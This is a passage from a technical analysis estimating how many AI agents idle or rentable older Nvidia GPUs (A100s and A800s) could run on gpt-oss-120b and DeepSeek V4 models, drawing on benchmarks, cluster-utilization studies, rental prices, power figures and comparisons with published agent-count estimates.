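Gains are larger for new models and for agent workloads, which developers have only recently begun to optimise. Quilici and colleagues describe several changes to SGLang, another program for serving models. One change stopped it from preparing new code for nearly every context length it encountered, and raised output by 27% in a test with 384 sessions.

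In another test, on V4 Pro, the developers made the server alternate more evenly between reading and writing. Output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

Such gains don't necessarily add up, because two fixes may remove the same bottleneck. Many also apply only to particular chips. Developers wrote these fixes mostly while working on Blackwell and AMD's recent chips, and Hopper already gets less attention for the largest models. Changes to scheduling and cache handling should carry over to an A100 fairly easily, but faster multiplication code often has to be rewritten for each GPU generation.

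### From the H200 to the A100

The published results from AA-AgentPerf's launch, AgentX and imec don't include the A100. Kim and colleagues tested one, but with a much smaller model and much shorter contexts. The H200 results are a better starting point for the larger reference models.

imec's V4 Flash server makes a convenient base, because four H200s are similar to eight 80 GB A100s in some respects:

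| | Eight A100s | Four H200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 640 GB | 564 GB | 1.13 |
| Memory bandwidth | 16.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 0.85 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 2,496 TFLOPS | 3,956 TFLOPS | 0.63 |
| Fastest suitable format for V4 Flash | 2,496 TFLOPS (16-bit) | 7,916 TFLOPS (8-bit) | 0.32 |

The A100 server should achieve 85% of the H200 server's output if bandwidth is the bottleneck, or 32% if arithmetic is the bottleneck and the H200s gain the full benefit of their 8-bit format. The H200 server's output is 1,717 tokens per second, so the A100 server should produce 540 to 1,460 tokens per second, or 47 to 126 million output tokens a day. Each A100 would produce about 70 to 180 tokens per second.

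By the same ratios, the 64 sessions on imec's server correspond to 20 to 54 on A100s, or 2.5 to 7 per A100. Each of the 64 sessions received an average of 27 tokens per second, including time waiting for tools. If sessions spent half their time writing, each received about 54 tokens per second while writing. The closest calculated figure is therefore 18 agents per A100, which assumed a target of 60 tokens per second. That is 2.6 to 7 times the number extrapolated from imec's server.

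The calculated figure of 111 agents per A100 at 20 tokens per second seems even less reliable. V4 Pro's cache seems to be larger than estimated, and if V4 Flash's is larger by the same factor, it needs about 26 kilobytes per token instead of 7. An A100 would then have room for 28 sessions of 60,000 tokens if each cache is stored on one GPU, as vLLM recommends. It would have room for only about 4 if every GPU keeps a full copy of every cache, as software that divides the attention heads would require.

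About 60 sessions with the same cache size would fill imec's four H200s, close to the point where their output collapsed. This supports the larger estimate, though it could be a coincidence, since imec doesn't give its context lengths.

Artificial Analysis' result for V4 Pro is 11 agents on eight H200s. Scaling this by the table's ratios between two A100 servers and one H200 server suggests that two A100 servers would carry about 4 to 10 agents, before allowing for the slower network between them. There is no comparable H200 result for gpt-oss-120b, but repeating the earlier calculation with the overall efficiency of 0.2 from imec's test, instead of 0.5, gives about 9 agents per A100 at 20 tokens per second.

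| Model | Agents per A100, calculated | Agents per A100, adjusted to measurements |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 at 20 tokens/s | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 at 60 tokens/s | 2.5–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 at 20 tokens/s | 0.2–0.6 |

Predictions scaled from hardware specifications can be far off, as the AA-AgentPerf results show. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the H200's 8-bit arithmetic speed and 1.7 times its bandwidth. Scaling down the GB300 result by these ratios would predict 23 to 34 agents per H200, 16 to 25 times the measured 1.4. Some of that error comes from differences in tuning and from the faster links in the GB300 rack, but both would also affect a comparison between the H200 and the A100.

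The error should be smaller for models that leave plenty of memory free. As a matter of judgement, a margin of a factor of three in either direction seems reasonable for gpt-oss-120b and V4 Flash, and a factor of ten for V4 Pro. An A100 could fall below the adjusted figures because it lacks 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and few people still write software for it. It could also exceed them, because imec's server was largely untuned and an operator with no users to satisfy can ignore the limits on waiting time that kept Artificial Analysis' counts low.

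## How much of the fleet could be put to work?

Estimates most easily go wrong in the usable share, u, because people use "utilization" for several different losses. The other terms of the equations already include some of them. For example, the output measured on imec's V4 Flash server already reflects the time its agents spent waiting for tools, so halving that output to allow for waiting would count the waiting twice.

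| Loss | Where it counts |
|---|---|
| Chips that have failed for good or gone to scrap | N, the number of working chips |
| Memory and arithmetic running below their rated speed | r, the tokens per second per chip |
| Slow links between chips, or between servers that share a model | r |
| Agents waiting for tools | a(s), through the generating share |
| Repairs and restarts | u |
| Chips in sites too small to hold the model | u, separately for each model |
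| Time when owners are using their chips | u |
| Free hours without enough work to fill the server | u |

The usable share is the product of four fractions:

u = uptime × chips in large enough sites × time free of the owner's work × free time filled with agents

Epoch AI's model of world serving capacity has the kind of figures that belong in r instead. Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on Nvidia GPUs. In the fit, the GPUs reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure also includes the effect of time chips spend exchanging data, and it lies between the efficiency factors of 0.2 and 0.5 used above for the A100. All these figures are for servers with plenty of work, so they don't account for idle time.

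The Delta supercomputer's 99.4% availability suggests that uptime makes little difference. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) cites a study of Delta that recommends keeping about 5% more H100s than the work requires. An uptime factor of 0.95 to 0.99 is reasonable.

### What monitoring tools report

Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which a GPU is running any program. An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job that uses only one of them can still show up as 100% utilization.

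A more detailed counter gives the average share of these units that have work, but a unit also counts as busy while it waits for memory. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* warns that a GPU can look busy for reasons that have little to do with useful output. During decoding, for example, an A100 server running V4 Flash could look almost fully busy with one request or with 256, although its ceiling is 24 times higher with 256. Neither counter gives the share of peak throughput, so multiplying r by either one would be a mistake.

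### How busy real clusters are

Sheinberg and colleagues monitored a Princeton cluster of 319 A100s for ten days in autumn 2024. On average, 29% of the arithmetic units were active and 16% of GPU memory was in use. Users still waited a median of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. The scheduler gives each job whole GPUs, and half the jobs kept less than 5% of their GPUs' arithmetic units busy.

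*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) followed 756 GPUs, including 64 A100s, at another academic site for 31 days. During jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. They had a program loaded but did almost nothing 15% of the time, and had no program loaded the remaining 24%.

*Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for companies because it measured how much extra work idle GPUs could do. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, runs low-priority jobs on about 8,050 GPUs when their regular services are quiet. Over a week, these jobs ran for an average of 34.6% of the time and did as much work as 2,170 dedicated GPUs, or 27% of the cluster. They delayed the regular services' first tokens by less than 5%.

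Tencent has this much slack because it provides enough GPUs for its services to answer quickly at peak times, which is more than they need on average. *ROSE* (2026) found even more slack in a test that replayed a day of production requests to a small model on eight H800s, the export version of the H100. On average, only 18.9% of the arithmetic units were active.

Services with many rarely used models can waste even more GPU capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba Cloud cut the number of GPUs behind part of its model marketplace from 1,192 to 213 by letting each GPU serve several models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. This is an extreme case, because most clusters have fewer models to combine.

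### Office hours and queues

A server that is full for eight hours each weekday is in use for 24% of the week, close to the 15–22% average GPU utilization that imec cites for companies' internal developer tools. Demand for such tools is near zero overnight, dips at lunch and peaks in the afternoon, but the owner has to buy enough hardware for the peak.

*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied two weeks of requests to an agent platform that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. Schedules and other automatic triggers started 36% of the tasks, and these were spread more evenly over the day than the tasks people started. They also had shorter inputs, with a median of 27,400 tokens against 52,000 for the tasks people started, so they would use less GPU time at night than you would expect from their number.

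On weekday nights, requests to the platform fell to 17.6% of the daytime level, but GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Longer tasks at night may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that a server counts as busy even when its batch is nearly empty. If so, the platform had much more spare capacity at night than its utilization figure suggests.

An operator with a long queue of tasks could fill those hours, so the last fraction in the formula could be close to 1 for its own servers. But it can only fill chips it controls. At Princeton, people waited days for GPUs while most of the arithmetic capacity in the same cluster was idle. Capacity spread over thousands of universities, companies and small cloud firms is even harder to combine, because each owner has its own scheduler, security rules and busy periods.

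Work that tolerates interruptions suits scattered chips best. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes software that spreads such work over whatever mix of GPUs is available, and reports that it cut one application's running time by 98.1%. An agent can also pause, but it has to save or recompute its long context each time.

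### Site size decides which model can run

The table shows the largest reference model that different sites can run. Session counts assume contexts of 60,000 tokens.

| Hardware in one place | Largest reference model |
|---|---|
| One 40 GB A100 | None |
| Two 40 GB A100s | gpt-oss-120b, with room for about 2 sessions |
| One 80 GB A100 | gpt-oss-120b, with room for about 4 sessions |
| Four 80 GB or eight 40 GB A100s | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
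| Eight 80 GB A100s | DeepSeek V4 Flash, with much more room for caches |
| Two linked servers with eight 80 GB A100s each | DeepSeek V4 Pro |

Princeton's cluster, for example, has 20 servers with two 40 GB A100s each and 69 servers with four 80 GB A100s each. About 87% of its A100s are therefore in servers that could run V4 Flash, and the rest are in servers that could barely run gpt-oss-120b.

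V4 Pro would need four of the larger servers, because three would leave no room for caches. Each server has a single 100-gigabit network card, which gives each GPU about 3 GB/s, compared with 25 GB/s in a typical eight-GPU A100 server. If every layer were split across all four servers, the GPUs could use only about 8% of their peak arithmetic when reading input, by DeepSeek's ratio of arithmetic to link speed. Giving each server its own block of consecutive layers would need far less network traffic, but the servers would then have to work on separate, smaller batches to stay busy, which is inefficient for a mixture of experts.

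Borrowing a chip that its owner is still using is harder than taking over an empty one, because the owner's model usually stays in memory. *Harvest* (2026) collects figures on memory use, including averages of 43% in one cloud provider's inference cluster and 42% at ByteDance. An 80 GB card at 43% has 46 GB free, too little for gpt-oss-120b. Eight such cards have 365 GB free between them, enough for V4 Flash. But in one cluster used to develop language models, half the GPUs had more than 75% of their memory in use.

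A model that is split over several cards also needs them all to be free at once. In 32% of the cases Liu and colleagues examined, the cards running a service were busy at only partly overlapping times. Tencent's scheduler therefore gives a multi-GPU job a group of cards only if the busy periods of every pair overlap by at least 95%, so larger models can use less of the idle time than models that fit on one card.

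### Chips that owners already use

Many older chips have paying customers. The best evidence is CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In August, the large GPU cloud provider described itself as "largely sold out" of earlier Nvidia generations, and it had just signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029. It also said that prices for these chips were at or above what they were years ago.

Open models are one reason for this demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running them on fully utilized rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. At 20% utilization, the same tokens would cost five times as much, so anyone with idle GPUs has a strong reason to sell the spare hours.

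The market may have loosened since August. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that built up within weeks. The report covers Nvidia's advanced chips in general, but cheaper new chips would also draw customers away from A100s.

Current prices show that some A100s are available. According to Thunder Compute (2026), a cloud firm that rents out A100s itself, an 80 GB A100 costs $1.09 an hour at the cheapest provider it tracks, $3.43 at Amazon and $5.03 at Google. The median for a 40 GB card on Vast.ai, a marketplace for private owners, is $0.68, based on only five hosts. AIMultiple (2026) found that interruptible rentals were 60.5% cheaper than ordinary ones for GPUs it classes as legacy, and 46.2% cheaper for modern ones. This suggests that providers have more trouble renting out their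 older chips. These prices don't show how many A100s someone could rent before the price rose.

### Electricity

An eight-GPU A100 server draws up to about 6.5 kW. A million A100s fill 125,000 such servers and need 0.81 GW before cooling. The central estimate of 1.38 million working A100s and A800s would need 1.1 GW. If cooling and other losses add a quarter, the total is 1.4 GW, slightly less than the 1.5 GW that CoreWeave alone had in operation at the end of June 2026.

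Much of this power is already flowing. The GPUs that Lei and colleagues monitored used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at their rated power around the clock. If A100s behave the same way and the rest of each server always draws its maximum, a million of them already take about 0.58 GW. Running them flat out would add only 0.23 GW, at sites that already have the connections and cooling. An operator who moved chips to a new site would need a supply for their full load, about 8 MW for every 10,000 A100s. (Whether anyone would notice is a separate question.)

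### Three usable shares

The shares below apply to the 1.38 million A100s and A800s. They exclude V100s because there may be no software that can run the reference models on them.

| Which chips | Low | Central | High | Full-time chips at the central value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working chips | – | 100% | – | 1,380,000 |
| Idle or cheaply rentable | 5% | 20% | 40% | 276,000 |
| What a single operator could gather | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 14,000 |

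The top row shows the physical maximum, which is possible only if every owner stops its own work, no chip is under repair and all the chips are at large enough sites.

For idle capacity, the central value starts from the 27% of a cluster's work that Tencent recovered. Assuming that three quarters of the chips are in sites that can run V4 Flash and that uptime is 97%, this gives 20%. The three quarters is a judgement, somewhat below Princeton's 87% because many owners have only a few cards. The low value assumes that owners leave a tenth of their capacity free and that half the chips are in large enough sites. The high value assumes that half of capacity is free and that 85% of the chips are in such sites. The share for gpt-oss-120b could be slightly higher. For V4 Pro, which needs two linked servers to be free at the same time, even half these values may be too high.

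The idle share counts chips across all owners, and nobody could collect all of them. For a single operator, the best comparison is the training of GPT-4, which used about 24,000 A100s in 2022 according to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. That is 1.7% of the A100s and A800s still working, and using that many took one of the best-funded AI projects of its time. A low-end share of 0.1% would be 1,400 chips, about three times as many A100s as Delta has.

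If 14,000 A100s were available, renting them would cost about $11 million a month at $1.09 an hour each, or $35 million at Amazon's price. A buyer could combine scattered cards into larger servers, which a renter can't do. But an A100 rented around the clock at $1.09 an hour earns about $9,500 a year, so few owners with customers would sell one for the $2,000 estimated earlier.

A large cloud company or a government could go well beyond 2%. The company may already own more A100s than that, and the government could requisition chips within its borders. Chinese buyers alone received about a fifth of all A100s and A800s.

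## How have others estimated the number of AI agents?

Published estimates of how many AI agents a stock of chips could run range from 300,000 to 1.9 billion for chips shipped by the end of 2027, and one projection for 2035 reaches 72 billion. Each estimate covers either one company's chips or all the AI chips in the world, so none gives a separate figure for older GPUs. The estimates also use different definitions of an agent. Nearly all of them divide some measure of hardware capacity by the amount one agent needs, so their steps can still show which methods would work for A100s.

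### Copies on the training cluster

One method is to assume that a company that has just trained a model will use the same chips to run copies of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this to OpenAI's GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A model with 500 billion parameters needs 10¹² operations per token, so the chips could generate 3 million tokens per second. That is enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

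Davidson's estimate is in effect for older chips, because OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s. It comes to 12.5 copies and 125 tokens per second per A100, which would use 40% of the chip's peak arithmetic throughput. That rate is plausible for training, but the method leaves out memory. At 16 bits, such a model's weights take up 1,000 GB. Sixteen 80 GB A100s would have 280 GB left for the 200 copies they are supposed to run, or 1.4 GB each. Even gpt-oss-120b, a far smaller model, needs 2.2 GB for a 60,000-token session. The copies could hold short conversations, but probably not the long contexts that agents build up.

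The same reasoning gives much higher numbers for later models. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data needs a hundred times the training compute, but only ten times the compute per token. If training takes equally long, each such increase in scale multiplies the number of copies by ten. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that AI companies would eventually run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same year of millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

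### Tokens a person gets through

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) starts from the work done instead of the number of copies. It puts OpenAI's chips at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of them (about 480,000) serving models. These would perform around 10²⁵ operations a day, roughly 12% of what the same number of H100s could do at their peak 8-bit speed. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

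Usage figures suggest a total at the lower end of the range. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding 25% for outside developers brings this to 20 trillion. The combined median of the two approaches is 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into an equivalent number of people in two ways. One uses the speed of human thought, which it puts at 380 words per minute. The other uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically spent 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour.

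| Basis | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5's tokens on software tasks | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |

The combined median is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, though the post's abstract has tens of millions. The post also compares the result with an older method, which divides computing power by that of a human brain. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, OpenAI's chips would equal about 116,000 people. That is about a sixtieth of 7 million, though the post gives the gap as 500-fold.

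Denain and colleagues call the estimate speculative. It applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and it ignores how fast the agents run. They add that memory bandwidth limits how fast a model generates text when contexts are long, which would lower the 12% figure.

### GPUs, revenue and electricity

Bojie Li's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) uses three methods to estimate how many AI agents the world's computing power could support. Li assumes that each agent, or "digital employee", writes 100 tokens per second for 160 hours a month, which comes to 57.6 million tokens. He counts the compute for reading input as zero because nearly all the input comes from the cache.

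The headline figure of 6.8 million comes from counting GPUs:

1. The world has about 6 million H200-equivalents, of which 60%, or 3.6 million, run models.
2. That makes 450,000 servers with eight GPUs each.
3. A server writes 3,000 tokens per second at its peak, or 1,500 after a 50% allowance for spare capacity.
4. At 100 tokens per second each, a server supports 15 employees, for a total of 6.75 million.

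The throughput is reasonable. imec's four H200s generated 1,717 tokens per second with V4 Flash, so eight would generate about 3,400. But reading the input also takes compute, even when most of it is cached.

For the revenue method, Bojie Li added up the main providers' yearly AI revenue, which came to about $90 billion, or $7.5 billion a month. At $15 per million output tokens, an AI employee costs $864 a month, so that revenue would pay for 8.7 million of them. The estimate falls to 5.2 million with a top model at $25 per million tokens and rises to 310 million with DeepSeek V3.2 at $0.42. Li sets aside the last figure because he considers DeepSeek V3.2 too weak for the job.

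The two methods count different things, although they seem to confirm each other. The GPU method counts employees working at the same moment, while the revenue method counts the person-months of work that customers could buy. If the GPUs ran around the clock, the same servers would support 28 million employees working 40-hour weeks in shifts. Revenue also depends on profit margins, and he puts the total markup between bare infrastructure and the final customer at 24-fold.

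His electricity method divides 10 GW by 650 watts per employee to get 15.4 million. Fifteen employees would draw 9.8 kW, which is plausible for an eight-GPU server with its cooling. He therefore probably derived the wattage from the same throughput figure as the GPU count. If so, this method is a check on the power supply, not on the number of agents per chip.

Bojie Li projects 72 billion digital employees in 2035. He assumes that there will be 60 times as many GPUs as in 2026 and that models will be 52 times as efficient, but those two factors alone would give 21 billion.

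### Memory bandwidth per copy

Dean's forecast supplements AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expects the leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model by the end of 2027, each generating 500 words per second. The copies would use 6% of the company's compute. He projects that the company will have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, and 6% of that is 0.9 to 1.2 million, or about one H100-equivalent per copy.

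The count is low because each copy is so fast. Each produces 500 words (about 670 tokens) per second, which is 50 times the human thinking speed Dean assumes. In principle, 50 million copies running at human speed could produce the same output, if there were enough memory for all their contexts. Dean assumes mostly specialised inference chips and large gains in algorithms, and he warns that this part of the forecast depends heavily on the scenario.

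His worldwide chip total does include A100s. He counts chips that meet a minimum density and have a processing performance (speed multiplied by the number of bits per operation) of at least 4,000. The A100 reaches 4,992, while the V100 is excluded because it reaches only 2,000. But he converts everything to H100-equivalents and never reports the A100s separately.

Neither a chip count nor a speed is enough without a context length. In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s could write with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate required at least 35 tokens per second for each user. Dividing the output by 35 gives the largest number of requests the chips could serve at once:

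| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Requests at once | Requests per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 168 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

Context length alone changes the result 40-fold. The gap would be smaller for agents, because the 40-fold figure assumes that the model processes every input from the beginning, while agents can load most of their input from a cache.

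### Memory supply times agents per chip

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, gives a much higher figure for the chips of the next few years. Li and Bye reason that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to GB300-equivalents and multiply by the number of agents that each can serve. They count an agent as a single session that never stops, running on the kind of model that powers Claude Code or Codex.

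Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates the number of AI agents at 33 to 171 million with the most capable models and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

If Li and Bye used the 57.5 V4 Pro agents per GB300 that Wccftech reported, 1.9 billion agents would require roughly 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each of these would run only one to five frontier agents, so the choice of model alone would change the result by a factor of 11 to 58.

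These totals also depend on all the chips running agents. For their revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. Applying that share to the number of agents gives 7 to 34 million on frontier models. Li and Bye caution that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' deployment, and that demand may not grow fast enough to keep so many agents in use.

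### From running time to human hours

A session that runs nonstop covers 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert their frontier range into 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and 1.9 billion agents into 8 billion employees. They note that the comparison covers only working hours, and that agents can be much faster than people while the quality of their work varies.

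Tokens are a better measure of an agent's work than hours. Take the earlier example of an agent on gpt-oss-120b that writes 20 tokens per second and spends 61% of its time generating. In a week it produces 7.4 million tokens. Epoch AI's two conversions for GPT-5 then give very different amounts of human work:

| Conversion | Forty-hour weeks per agent |
|---|---|
| Running time | 4.2 |
| Speed of human thought | 6.1 |
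| 100,000 tokens per human hour | 1.8 |
| 1 million tokens per human hour | 0.18 |

On software tasks, the agent would therefore do between a fifth of one person's work and nearly two people's work. To work as fast as one person, it would have to average 28 to 280 tokens per second, including waiting time. The last two rows are only a rough guide for gpt-oss-120b, which may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5.

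Agents can also work faster than people. Bojie Li thinks one digital employee can produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as a person working without AI. He expects no such advantage when the agent has to click through ordinary desktop programs. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the best agent succeeded about as often as people did (72.7% against 72.4%), but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

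Quality is harder to express as a ratio. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Ten agents that all fall short of a standard can't substitute for one that meets it. Where results are easy to check, as with code that has to pass a set of tests, an operator can get around this by discarding the failures, though the discarded attempts still use tokens.

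In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell raised another problem with adding up workers. He argued that even millions of automated researchers may be held back by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and combine their work. This matters less for separate tasks, such as answering a million customers, than for one large project.

### Why the results are so far apart

Most of the difference between the estimates disappears when they are compared by output per chip. The table breaks each total into its parts, using the authors' figures where available and the reconstructions above otherwise.

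| Estimate | Chips used | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 24,000 A100s | 125 | 10 | 300,000 |
| Dean | About 1 million H100-equivalents | About 650 | 670 | 1 million |
| Bojie Li | 3.6 million H200-equivalents | 190 | 100 | 6.8 million |
| Denain and colleagues | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 460 | 94, for 8 hours a day | 7 million |
| Li and Bye, V4 Pro | About 33 million GB300-equivalents | – | – | 1.9 billion |

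In the first four rows, output per chip varies only about fivefold, even though the models and chips are several years apart. The speed that counts as one agent varies 67-fold, and the number of chips varies 150-fold. Including the last row, the number of chips varies about 1,400-fold. Dean's estimate uses twice as many chips as Denain and colleagues' and a higher output per chip, but it gives a seventh as many agents because each agent runs much faster.

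The similar output per chip is partly a coincidence, because a large model on new hardware can run as slowly as a small one on old hardware. The similarity is therefore no reason to expect the same rate from an A100 running V4 Flash.

### What carries over to older chips

Li and Bye's total excludes older GPUs because it counts only memory shipped from 2025 onward. Their method would still work for A100s if someone measured how many agents one can serve. Without that measurement, the estimate depends heavily on how one converts between chips. Scaling by memory would suggest 16 V4 Pro agents per A100, since an 80 GB A100 has 28% of a GB300's memory. Li's inference index, combined with the A100's specifications, suggests 0.7 to 1.4. Scaling from the H200 benchmark gave 0.2 to 0.6, and compared with that range, using memory size alone would overstate the number at least 27-fold.

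The training-cluster method is less accurate for modern open models, even though its inputs came from A100s. At 40% of peak arithmetic, an A100 running V4 Flash would generate 4,800 tokens per second, because the model has only 13 billion active parameters. The estimate scaled from imec's server was 70 to 180 tokens per second.

Memory bandwidth is a better basis for the estimate. Epoch AI calculates the total bandwidth of shipped AI chips by multiplying quarterly sales by each chip's specification. Where it doesn't know which version of a chip sold best, it uses the geometric mean of the versions' bandwidths. For the two versions of the A100, that would be 1,781 GB/s, which is within 15% of either, so not knowing the sales mix adds little error. The larger uncertainties are how much of the bandwidth the software can use and how much cache each agent needs.

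Revenue can't be used to estimate the number of agents on older GPUs, because cloud companies don't report what they earn from A100s alone. Electricity could set a limit on how many chips run, but a figure in watts per agent already assumes a number of agents per chip. The conversion from tokens to human work is the easiest to apply to older GPUs, because it depends on the model and the task, not on which chip produced the tokens.

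## How many agents does the calculation give for the older fleet?

The idle part of the older fleet could run about 2.5 million agents at once on gpt-oss-120b and generate about 2.6 trillion output tokens a day. A realistic range is 0.6 to 10.5 million agents. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the central estimate is only about 48,000 agents. These totals are original calculations that cover A100s and A800s but not V100s.

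### One case, line by line

The example assumes gpt-oss-120b, contexts of 60,000 tokens and a speed target of 20 tokens per second.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A100s and A800s sold | 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.12 million | 1.82 million |
| Still working | × 76% | 1.38 million |
| Free for agents | × 20% (27% free time × 75% in large enough sites × 97% uptime) | 276,000 full-time chips |
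| **Concurrent agents** | × 9 per chip | **2.5 million** |
| Average output per agent | 20 tokens/s × 61% generating share | 12.2 tokens/s |
| Output per chip | 9 × 12.2 | 110 tokens/s |
| Output of all free chips | 276,000 × 110 | 30 million tokens/s |
| **Output per day** | × 86,400 seconds | **2.6 trillion tokens** |

The calculation uses 9 agents per chip, the figure adjusted to imec's measurements, rather than the 27 that came from specifications alone. The output per chip assumes those 9 agents running at the same speed, so the agent count and the output describe the same way of running the fleet.

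The "full-time chips" are mostly spare hours on chips that do other work the rest of the day, so the 2.5 million is an average. The actual number would be higher at night and lower during office hours.

The example also treats every chip as an 80 GB version. A 40 GB A100 has slower memory, so the same method gives between 5 and 6 agents per chip in an eight-GPU server. If half the fleet were 40 GB chips, the total would fall to about 2.0 million agents.

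### Why the daily total should leave out cached input

Each agent in the example sends a request every 43 seconds, and nearly all of the input comes from the cache.

| Kind of token | Per request | All free chips, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 523 | 2.6 trillion |
| New input | 1,500 | 7.5 trillion |
| Cached input | 58,500 | 293 trillion |

Adding the three rows together would make the daily total 116 times as large, although the server does very little work for most cached tokens. The choice matters a great deal in comparisons with published figures, which often mix input and output. Epoch AI cites a claim by Google that it serves 1.2 billion tokens per second, very likely including input, and estimates that about 130 million of them are output. The older fleet's idle chips would process three times as many tokens as Google if all input counts, but write only a quarter as many. (Google's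 average model may also be larger or smaller than gpt-oss-120b.)

Each agent writes about 1.05 million output tokens a day, close to Epoch AI's estimate of around a million for each Meta employee. Epoch AI expects that software engineers who use AI daily would together need 10 to 350 trillion tokens a day if they each used as much as staff at Meta or Apple. The idle older chips could supply about a quarter of the lower figure.

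### Results for the three models

The calculation uses different inputs for the other two models. An A100 can run 2.5 to 7 agents with V4 Flash (geometric mean 4.2) and 0.2 to 0.6 with V4 Pro (geometric mean 0.35). Because V4 Pro needs two linked servers, its usable share is half that of the other models.

| Model | Usable share | Agents per chip | Average output per agent | Output per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
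| gpt-oss-120b | 20% (5–40%) | 9 (3–27) | 12.2 tokens/s | 110 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20% (5–40%) | 4.2 (1.4–12.6) | 27 tokens/s | 113 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10% (2.5–20%) | 0.35 (0.035–3.5) | 17.6 tokens/s | 6.2 tokens/s |

The speeds vary across the three rows. V4 Flash agents write at about 54 tokens per second, as on imec's server. V4 Pro agents write at 20, as in AA-AgentPerf, where pauses are so short that agents spend roughly 88% of their time writing.

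In the next table, the low case uses the lowest value of every input, including 0.74 million working chips, and the high case uses the highest values, including 2.29 million working chips.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concurrent agents** | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 110,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52,000 | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 650 | 48,000 | 1.6 million |
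| **Output tokens per day** | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.12 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 26 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.12 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 27 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.001 trillion | 0.07 trillion | 2.4 trillion |

V4 Flash generates as much text as gpt-oss-120b with half as many agents, because each agent runs about twice as fast. V4 Pro is much further behind.

All these figures are for idle or cheaply rentable capacity. The central values for the other two usable shares are:

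| Which chips | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working chips | 12.4 million | 5.8 million | 480,000 |
| Idle or cheaply rentable | 2.5 million | 1.2 million | 48,000 |
| What a single operator could gather | 124,000 | 58,000 | 4,800 |

The first row is the physical maximum. The last row assumes that an operator who wants to run V4 Pro obtains its chips as complete, linked servers.

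### A more realistic range

The low and high cases for gpt-oss-120b differ by a factor of more than 200. That range is far too wide to be reasonable, because its ends require the inputs to be all at their worst or all at their best. If each of the five main inputs has a 5% chance of being below its low value, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all five are below is about one in 3 million.

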